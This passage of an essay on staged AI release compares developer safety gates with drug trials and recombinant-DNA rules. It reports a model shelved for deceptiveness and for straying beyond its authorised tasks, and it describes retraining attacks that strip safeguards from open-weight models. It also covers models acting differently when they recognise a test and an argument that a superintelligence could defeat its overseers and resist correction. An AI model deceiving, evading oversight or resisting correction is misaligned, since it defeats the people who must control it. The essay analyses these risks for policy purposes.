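Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had designed the model to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks. Two weeks may be enough for experts to look for ways round those refusals, but it is much less time than the Glasswing partners have needed for repairs. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

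Google then began again with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model about two weeks after Argon's wide release and gave it first to the US government and some trusted defenders, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). The defenders get access through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each applicant's background and security history. Partners may use the models only for defence and research, must track which employees use them, and may not share access. These rules make misuse and leaks less likely, but they mean Google learns mostly how people who follow rules use the models.

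### Somebody has to watch, and be able to undo it

Developers learn from a release stage only if someone monitors it. OpenAI's staff were monitoring the April 2025 update to GPT-4o after its release, but by then every user had it. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. Meta's system relies on a rule for much of that decision, so that a tired engineer doesn't have to judge whether an unusual graph matters.

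The other condition is that the developer can undo the release. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. But a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't easily download a fix, so technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Before relying on a rollback, a developer should check that it would work on systems the fault has already damaged.

AI models with published weights can't be rolled back. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one popular site, and OpenAI has no central way to monitor what they do with their copies.

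A developer can still run a hosted version first and publish the weights later. Stability AI began that way in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman, so the company could no longer choose when the next stage began. This kind of staged release therefore depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer is ready to publish them.

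Even without a leak, a hosted stage doesn't test what people will do once they have the weights. While the developer runs the model, it can filter requests and block users. People who have the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to drop its other safeguards. Casper and colleagues find that even safeguards designed to resist retraining tend to fail within a few hundred training steps when outsiders attack them. Undoing a stronger defence might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

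A developer can attack its own safeguards in this way before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Developers could also let outsiders retrain a hosted model and watch what they try. That would show some realistic misuse, though anyone seriously planning harm might wait until the weights are released.

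Researchers are also looking for stages between hosting a model and publishing it. One idea is to run part of the model on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so that nobody can use it without the developer's help. But passing data back and forth slows the model down, and an attacker may reconstruct the missing part. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 had.

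Publishing a model's weights can be reasonable, because open models spread power more widely and let independent researchers study systems that a company might otherwise keep to itself. But the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published, and can use what it learns afterwards only to improve the next model. It therefore needs better evidence before release than a developer who can withdraw its product.

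### How experts rank staged release

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing serious risks from AI. One was to deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few applications and users and widening access as monitoring increased confidence that the models were safe. Developers would also have to go through a hosted stage before publishing a model's weights.

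The experts considered a wide range of the measures effective, and at least 91% judged each one technically feasible. But staged deployment was not among the eight that stood out. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for independent audits before deployment.

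The ranking is weak evidence against staging. The experts assumed that the law would require each measure and that developers would carry it out well, so the ranking overrates assessments and audits if real ones tend to miss things. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. Reporting incidents is also a way to learn from use, and staged release reduces the harm involved because fewer people have the product when the first incident occurs.

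There is a good argument that staging is often unnecessary. Holding back a model that is only slightly more capable than those already public prevents little harm. If the developer has tested the model thoroughly and can block misuse, a few weeks with selected users may add little. The case for staging is stronger when a model is a large advance, as Mythos Preview was in finding security flaws, or when the tests are unreliable. Unreliable tests are a more general problem, given AI's evaluation gap.

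## Widen use only when stated evidence is in

Under staged release, a rollout continues unless somebody finds trouble. A stricter approach is to widen use only after the developer has produced evidence it promised in advance. The two approaches usually lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but not when it is missing. Suppose the heating firm's controllers stop reporting indoor temperatures for most of January. If the firm is only watching for complaints, it may hear none and expand to 100,000 homes. But if it promised to show a full winter without cold homes before expanding, it stays at 5,000 because it lacks the January data.

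The best argument for setting the standard early, as X did with its sea fuel, is that by the time results arrive, a company has spent the money and told investors the launch date, and its staff badly want a pass. Even honest researchers can fool themselves if they decide as they go whether to stop a trial. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of approving a useless drug. If they check the results after each fifth of the patients and stop at the first result that looks good enough, that chance rises to about 14%.

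There is some evidence from medicine that committing to a measure of success in advance matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure beforehand. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, which researchers could once have presented as the main result. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

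### What happens at each gate in a drug trial

Many fields use gates, such as the readiness levels that GAO wants a technology to reach before it goes into a system. Drug development has an unusually good public record of how many candidates get through. The participant numbers in the table are the usual ranges given by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The shares come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization and two research firms.

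| Stage | Main question | Usual participants | Typical grounds for stopping | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Severe side effects at doses too low to help | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients? | Up to several hundred | Too few patients improve | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment, and what harm does it do? | 300 to 3,000 | More harm in the treated group, or little hope of showing a benefit | 58% |
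| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new ones | Weak evidence, or risks too great for the benefit | 91% |

Researchers write the grounds for stopping into the trial plan. In a common phase 1 design for cancer drugs, doctors give the first dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more patients at one dose have severe side effects, the doctors stop raising the dose.

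Phase 2 plans often include a rule for giving up on drugs that don't work. Suppose a cancer drug is worth pursuing if it shrinks tumours in 30% of patients but not if it does so in only 10%. In a design the statistician Richard Simon published in 1989, doctors first treat ten patients and stop if fewer than two respond. This ends the trial early about 74% of the time if the drug's true response rate is 10%, and 15% if it is 30%. If the trial continues, they treat 19 more patients and need at least six responses among all 29. In large phase 3 trials, an independent committee usually checks the results during the trial, so that the company doesn't decide alone whether to continue.

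Multiplying the four shares gives about an 8% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, and it is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. In *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015* (2016), Richard Harrison found that where companies gave a reason, 52% of failures were because the drug didn't work well enough and 24% were because it wasn't safe. Most of the rest were business decisions.

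So the hard part is usually choosing a target in the body that affects the disease, rather than making a chemical that people can tolerate. Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. A company can check that link before it treats anyone, so it is a cheap early test of the hard part. Phase 2 can't easily come first, because doctors need to know a tolerable dose before they can test whether the drug works.

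### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

A drug regulator decides about one product at a time, but in the 1970s biologists had to set rules for a whole new method, recombinant DNA, which meant joining DNA from different organisms and growing it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying, say, DNA from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Biologists had never seen this happen but couldn't rule it out. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

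In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg and four colleagues sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category to one of four levels of containment. Minimal containment was enough for combining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature. Random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals called for moderate containment because they were more likely to include hidden viruses that could infect people. The group thought some experiments, such as copying genes for powerful toxins, too dangerous to do at all.

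The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench (P1) to a sealed building with airlocks (P4). They also called for weakened bacteria as a second barrier. Before a strain could be used as the safer kind of host, its developers had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million would keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. Some experiments had to wait until such a strain was developed and certified.

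NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In one set of experiments, scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice with polyoma. Specialists on gut bacteria also concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH loosened its requirements in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special containment.

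This is probably the best example of wider use being allowed because of what people learned. Researchers could study the hazard directly, in small experiments behind strong barriers, without putting the public at risk. But the feared hazard turned out to be small, so biologists never had to show that they would keep restricting a valuable method after bad results. AI also differs in that each new model may be more dangerous than the one developers have just tested, whereas the bacteria stayed much the same while scientists studied them.

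### The AI companies' frameworks

The leading AI developers have written their own gates, often called frontier safety frameworks. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests whether its models have it, and adds stronger safeguards if they do. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

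| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Abilities that count | Help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems with wide access; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
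| Test | Evaluations and a written argument, in a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper expert tests where needed | Regular tests meant to give early warning |
| Safeguards | Filters, limits on access and protection against theft, rising with the threat | For "High" ability, before release; for "Critical" ability, during development as well | Security and limits on misuse, matched to the ability |
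| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |

Anthropic's version was still current in early December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a good gate. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). A company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which it can't do with a single test.

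In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold that then applied. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder to do with confidence and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

### Three tests of the gates in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait until engineers moved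 it to more secure systems. OpenAI also added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

These are real drawbacks, so the threshold was more than a formality. But OpenAI was also reacting to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and might have done less without that incident.

In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

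This is better evidence that a commercial developer will obey a gate, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch without waiting for users to report harm. It had already raised its general standard in August, when it announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But deception isn't one of the three categories of dangerous ability in the table, so a company that applied only the table's thresholds might have released the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

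In a securities filing on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

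Counting an expected speed-up is sensible, because the next model may already be in training by the time anyone can measure one. But meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy requires it to carry out its planned work on security and monitoring, and to have an outside expert review any risk report from which it cuts important information. It promises to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards.

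On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

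### A waiting period between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a law to slow every leading developer. He proposes required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Under these limits, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

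The wait limits how often a new model can help develop its successor. With a 75-day wait, a company could use new models this way at most about five times a year, even if training took no time. Researchers could continue development with older models in the meantime, but people would have a couple of months to study each new model before it helped develop another.

Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Amodei has said the period may grow, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The Straits Times suggests that the gap between 14 and 60 days reflects pressure from investors and rivals. If so, that pressure is a good argument for a law that binds everyone.

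A waiting period is a gate, though, only if the developer must produce some result before it can end. Otherwise it ends on a fixed day whether or not anyone has learned anything. The risk assessments and outside tests therefore matter at least as much as the number of days.

### Who sets the standard, and who can change it

A drug company proposes its own trial, but a regulator can object to the plan and decides whether the drug goes on sale. By contrast, an AI developer sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and then decides whether it has met it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that company's framework, finds that the company relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

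Anthropic agrees that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are good enough. Its outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and choose part of its board. Requiring this approval is a useful check when a company is most tempted to excuse itself, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

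Recombinant DNA had a similar problem, because most of the people at Asilomar were scientists who wanted the research to continue, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the riskier experiments while a panel of residents looked into them. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. People without special training could evidently reach a workable decision, at least when experts explained the issue to them.

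A developer that sets its own standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic has done so eight times since 2023. Its first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability didn't need those safeguards at the level it had first chosen, so reaching that level would only prompt more testing. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its best tests changed so often. Instead, it would have to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

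Some of this is ordinary learning. Anthropic's original policy required a round of tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late, used the extra days to improve the tests, and then lengthened the interval to six months on the grounds that rushed testing was worse. NIH rewrote its rules too, and few people now think it should have kept the strict ones. But a flexible rule is weaker against the pressure that gates are supposed to resist. A company that can choose the test after building the model can choose one the model will pass, perhaps without noticing.

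The rewrite of February 2026 is harder to defend as a response to what was learned. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit to doing the latter by itself. The company's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may well be true, but it is an argument about competition. NIH loosened its rules because scientists had found the hazard to be smaller than they had feared, and Anthropic doesn't justify this change that way.

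OpenAI had earlier revised its framework to take competitors' releases into account. The first version ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the 2025 version allowed OpenAI to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about these limits than to retain promises it won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise to stop that depends on what rivals do can still produce useful reports, but it offers little protection in a close race. In that case, the requirement to wait for evidence has to come from a government or an agreement among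 the developers.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Even a gate that nobody can rewrite will fail if it relies on the wrong measurement. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. In a phase 3 trial with about 15,000 patients, HDL rose by 72% compared with the start of the trial, so a regulator that required only better cholesterol would have approved the drug. But 93 patients taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group, according to *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007). Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

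On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

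In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests basing limits of this kind on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. To calculate it, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. The average of −ln(*p*) is called the *loss*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words.

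Loss has advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models soon get nearly full marks on most tests, but loss has kept falling as they improve, and lower loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills. It also gives rival companies one number to compare, which their current thresholds do not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubted that loss would work as a limit. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure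 of ability. The report also says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

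A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability had grown about half as fast as it had at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since companies would work harder on whatever the cap left out.

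Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would close the most obvious gap, and it would be harder to game several measures at once. But measuring these things takes more judgment than measuring loss. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

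Other critics think the frameworks require too little evidence or cover too few harms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and so hasn't committed to much. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI applies the framework only to dangers it can name and measure. In April 2025 the company had no release test for flattery, so even strict use of its existing tests would not have stopped the update to GPT-4o.

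## Two objections: step-by-step testing wastes time, or cannot show the worst failures

Advocates of decomposition, staged release and gates assume that a developer learns more by moving gradually and that the lessons are worth the wait. Two groups of critics disagree, for opposite reasons. Supporters of free experimentation think requiring evidence before each step does more harm than the failures it prevents would. Some AI researchers think no series of small tests could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity was safe, so nobody should build one yet.

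### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for free experimentation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about his ideas, the book opens by contrasting trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try something new until they can show it will do no harm. But people usually find out whether something is harmful by trying it, so a strict version of this rule would forbid the trials that could show it is harmless.

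Wildavsky called central efforts to predict and prevent dangers *anticipation*. He usually preferred *resilience*, the ability to cope with damage once it appears and learn from it. Suppose the heating firm has $10 million to spend on safety. It could buy extra sensors to prevent the one winter failure its engineers expect, or pay for repair crews and a stock of electric heaters. The crews and heaters would help after almost any failure, including one nobody had imagined, so the case for them is stronger when the firm is worse at predicting failures.

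He also thought people overlook the harm caution can do. If a new drug kills 50 patients, their families know who they were, but nobody can name the 500 people who would have been saved by a drug that a rule blocked. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, quotes his description of anticipation as a strategy "based on a fear of regret". In the freer society he wanted, many people would make small ventures into the unknown. Some would suffer for it, but everyone else would learn what the hazard was before committing to a response.

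Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had earlier argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it somewhere else. The people who face it next may have no practice in dealing with it, and those who no longer face it may cope badly if it returns.

Years before the book, Wildavsky set out an early version of these ideas in an article that called taking no risks the greatest risk of all. On 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, he denied that the accident refuted the article in a letter to American Scientist, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He thought accidents suggest that risk is a part of life.

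The aftermath partly supports him. Little radiation escaped, and American reactor operators improved their training and began sharing what they learned from mishaps. But little escaped because engineers had anticipated an accident and put the reactor inside a strong containment building, and that foresight allowed the industry to learn from its error.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, later promoted a similar approach to regulation under the name *permissionless innovation*. Under this approach, people may try new technologies and business models by default, and regulators deal with problems as they arise. Anyone who wants to stop a product must first make a strong case that it will do serious harm. Thierer often points to the internet of the 1990s, when American companies could start an online business without asking permission.

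Permissionless innovation shifts the burden of proof from the firm to anyone who objects. If the heating firm's January temperature readings are missing, the firm can still expand unless somebody can show that homes went cold, whereas a gate would stop it.

### Resilience in AI policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They borrow a list of four ways to govern a new technology from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm in advance, while liability makes somebody pay for it afterwards. Resilience means preparing beforehand to limit the damage when harm occurs.

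Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution are poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. They doubt that estimating probabilities helps. Insurers can price car insurance using records of millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Governments could fund research on how criminals really use AI, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Other measures, such as encouraging openly released models, are riskier. Open release would stop a few companies from holding all the power, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to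 control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But a model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public, so changing course would protect people only from later releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations to test AI in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let a similar system make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if only a few organisations had powerful AI, a failure at one of them would matter more.

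*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted something close to this. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. Both groups agreed that if AI able to match people at nearly everything arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology, but they still disagreed about whether such AI would arrive soon.

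### When people can afford to learn from errors

Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small enough to survive, and on people being able to undo them or at least stop repeating them. Suppose 1,000 towns each try a different heating controller, and each controller has a 1% chance of wrecking its town's heating system. About ten towns will lose their heating, and the other 990 can help them and avoid those designs. Now suppose all 1,000 towns install the same controller, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault that wrecks every system. The average number of towns harmed is still ten. But if the fault is there, every town loses its heating, so none can help the others or learn of the fault in time to avoid it.

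Repetition makes this worse. If each new step carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable loss, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is about 37% (0.99^100). If people can recover from each loss, the same 100 steps lead to one setback on average.

Trial and error therefore works well when a failure reaches few people at a time, shows up quickly and leaves others able to repair the damage. Most software meets these conditions, and technicians could repair even the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update. Leaded petrol did not meet them, because the harm built up for decades while cars came to depend on the fuel. Published model weights don't meet them either if the model turns out to be dangerous.

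Recovery also takes people and money, which may not be available when needed. In Project Glasswing, repairs to open-source software fell far behind the discovery of flaws. Before allowing errors to happen, anyone who relies on resilience should find out how quickly they can be repaired.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. The argument about powerful AI is largely over whether it is one of these exceptions.

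### The first attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that step-by-step testing cannot show the worst failures. Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could solve AI alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks having to succeed on the "first critical try" is lethal. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties this phrase to the first point at which one AI system, or several together, could kill or disempower everyone if they tried.

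Yudkowsky and Soares present the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows.

1. If AI keeps advancing, somebody may build a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity as a whole. It could kill everyone, and could resist any attempt to change its goals.
2. Today's methods don't let developers set an AI's goals precisely, so a superintelligence built with them would have goals that nobody intended.
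3. It would achieve those goals better without people, who use resources it needs and might build a rival.
4. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to defeat them.
5. A system that could defeat them has an option that no tested system really had, so the good behaviour of weaker systems doesn't show how this one will behave.
6. If it does try to defeat them, nobody will be able to correct it and start again.
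7. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they couldn't test, but only when they understand their machine very well. Nobody understands AI that well.

Some people who argue that testing cannot show the worst failures conclude that developers would fail at the first attempt that counts, and that nobody should build a superintelligence until people know how to direct its goals.

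An online supplement to the book, reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, illustrates the fifth premise with a colleague called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could beat him up or deny him the real job. You can therefore infer little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

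Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking that it has a real chance to take over. To trust the result, they would have to know that the AI was fooled and that it reasons in the laboratory much as it would if the chance were real. They would also need to know how that reasoning changes as the AI, or a successor it designs, becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would then be relying on an untested theory of AI instead of an untested AI.

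A plan to detect trouble early and switch the system off has a similar weakness, as Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the plan itself would have to work the first time. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is a little torn, since he feels that some such scheme ought to make things safer.

Warnings may come too late or be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. It later landed six crews on the Moon. When an AI model misbehaves, they say, its developers retrain it until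 the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

Their comparison for AI companies is OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. The company answered safety concerns by pointing to the sensors that monitored the hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also on the book's website, reports that nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder,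 and everyone else aboard.

The example is a good argument against monitoring without a theory of what the readings mean. But it also partly supports gradual testing, because the hull produced a warning almost a year before it failed, and outside experts had expected trouble. A company willing to stop could have used that information. It is less clear whether an AI that could recognise the danger of revealing its intentions would give a similar warning.

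Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which governments would monitor the most powerful AI chips and restrict the publication of research that makes superintelligence easier to build. They don't ask one company to give up while its rivals continue, and they would accept building a superintelligence in the coming decades if researchers had solved the problem first.

Adler isn't certain that they are right, but thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable if people could do something about it. The case for a treaty then depends less on every premise being true. But the treaty's drawbacks matter more if the risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to concentrating AI in a few hands would matter somewhat if the risk were 1%, but hardly at all if extinction were nearly certain.

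### Whether weaker systems can teach enough

People who resist the conclusion reject different premises. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a misaligned AI would be in a position to win, because they expect people to keep control of important decisions. They also expect defences outside the model, such as financial controls and safety rules, to catch what its developers miss. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

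Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent a widely used way of training AI on human feedback, rejects a different part of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures before then. Some defenders of Yudkowsky say that claim caricatures his view, and commenters on Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argue over whether Christiano describes him fairly. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much the earlier lessons will help.

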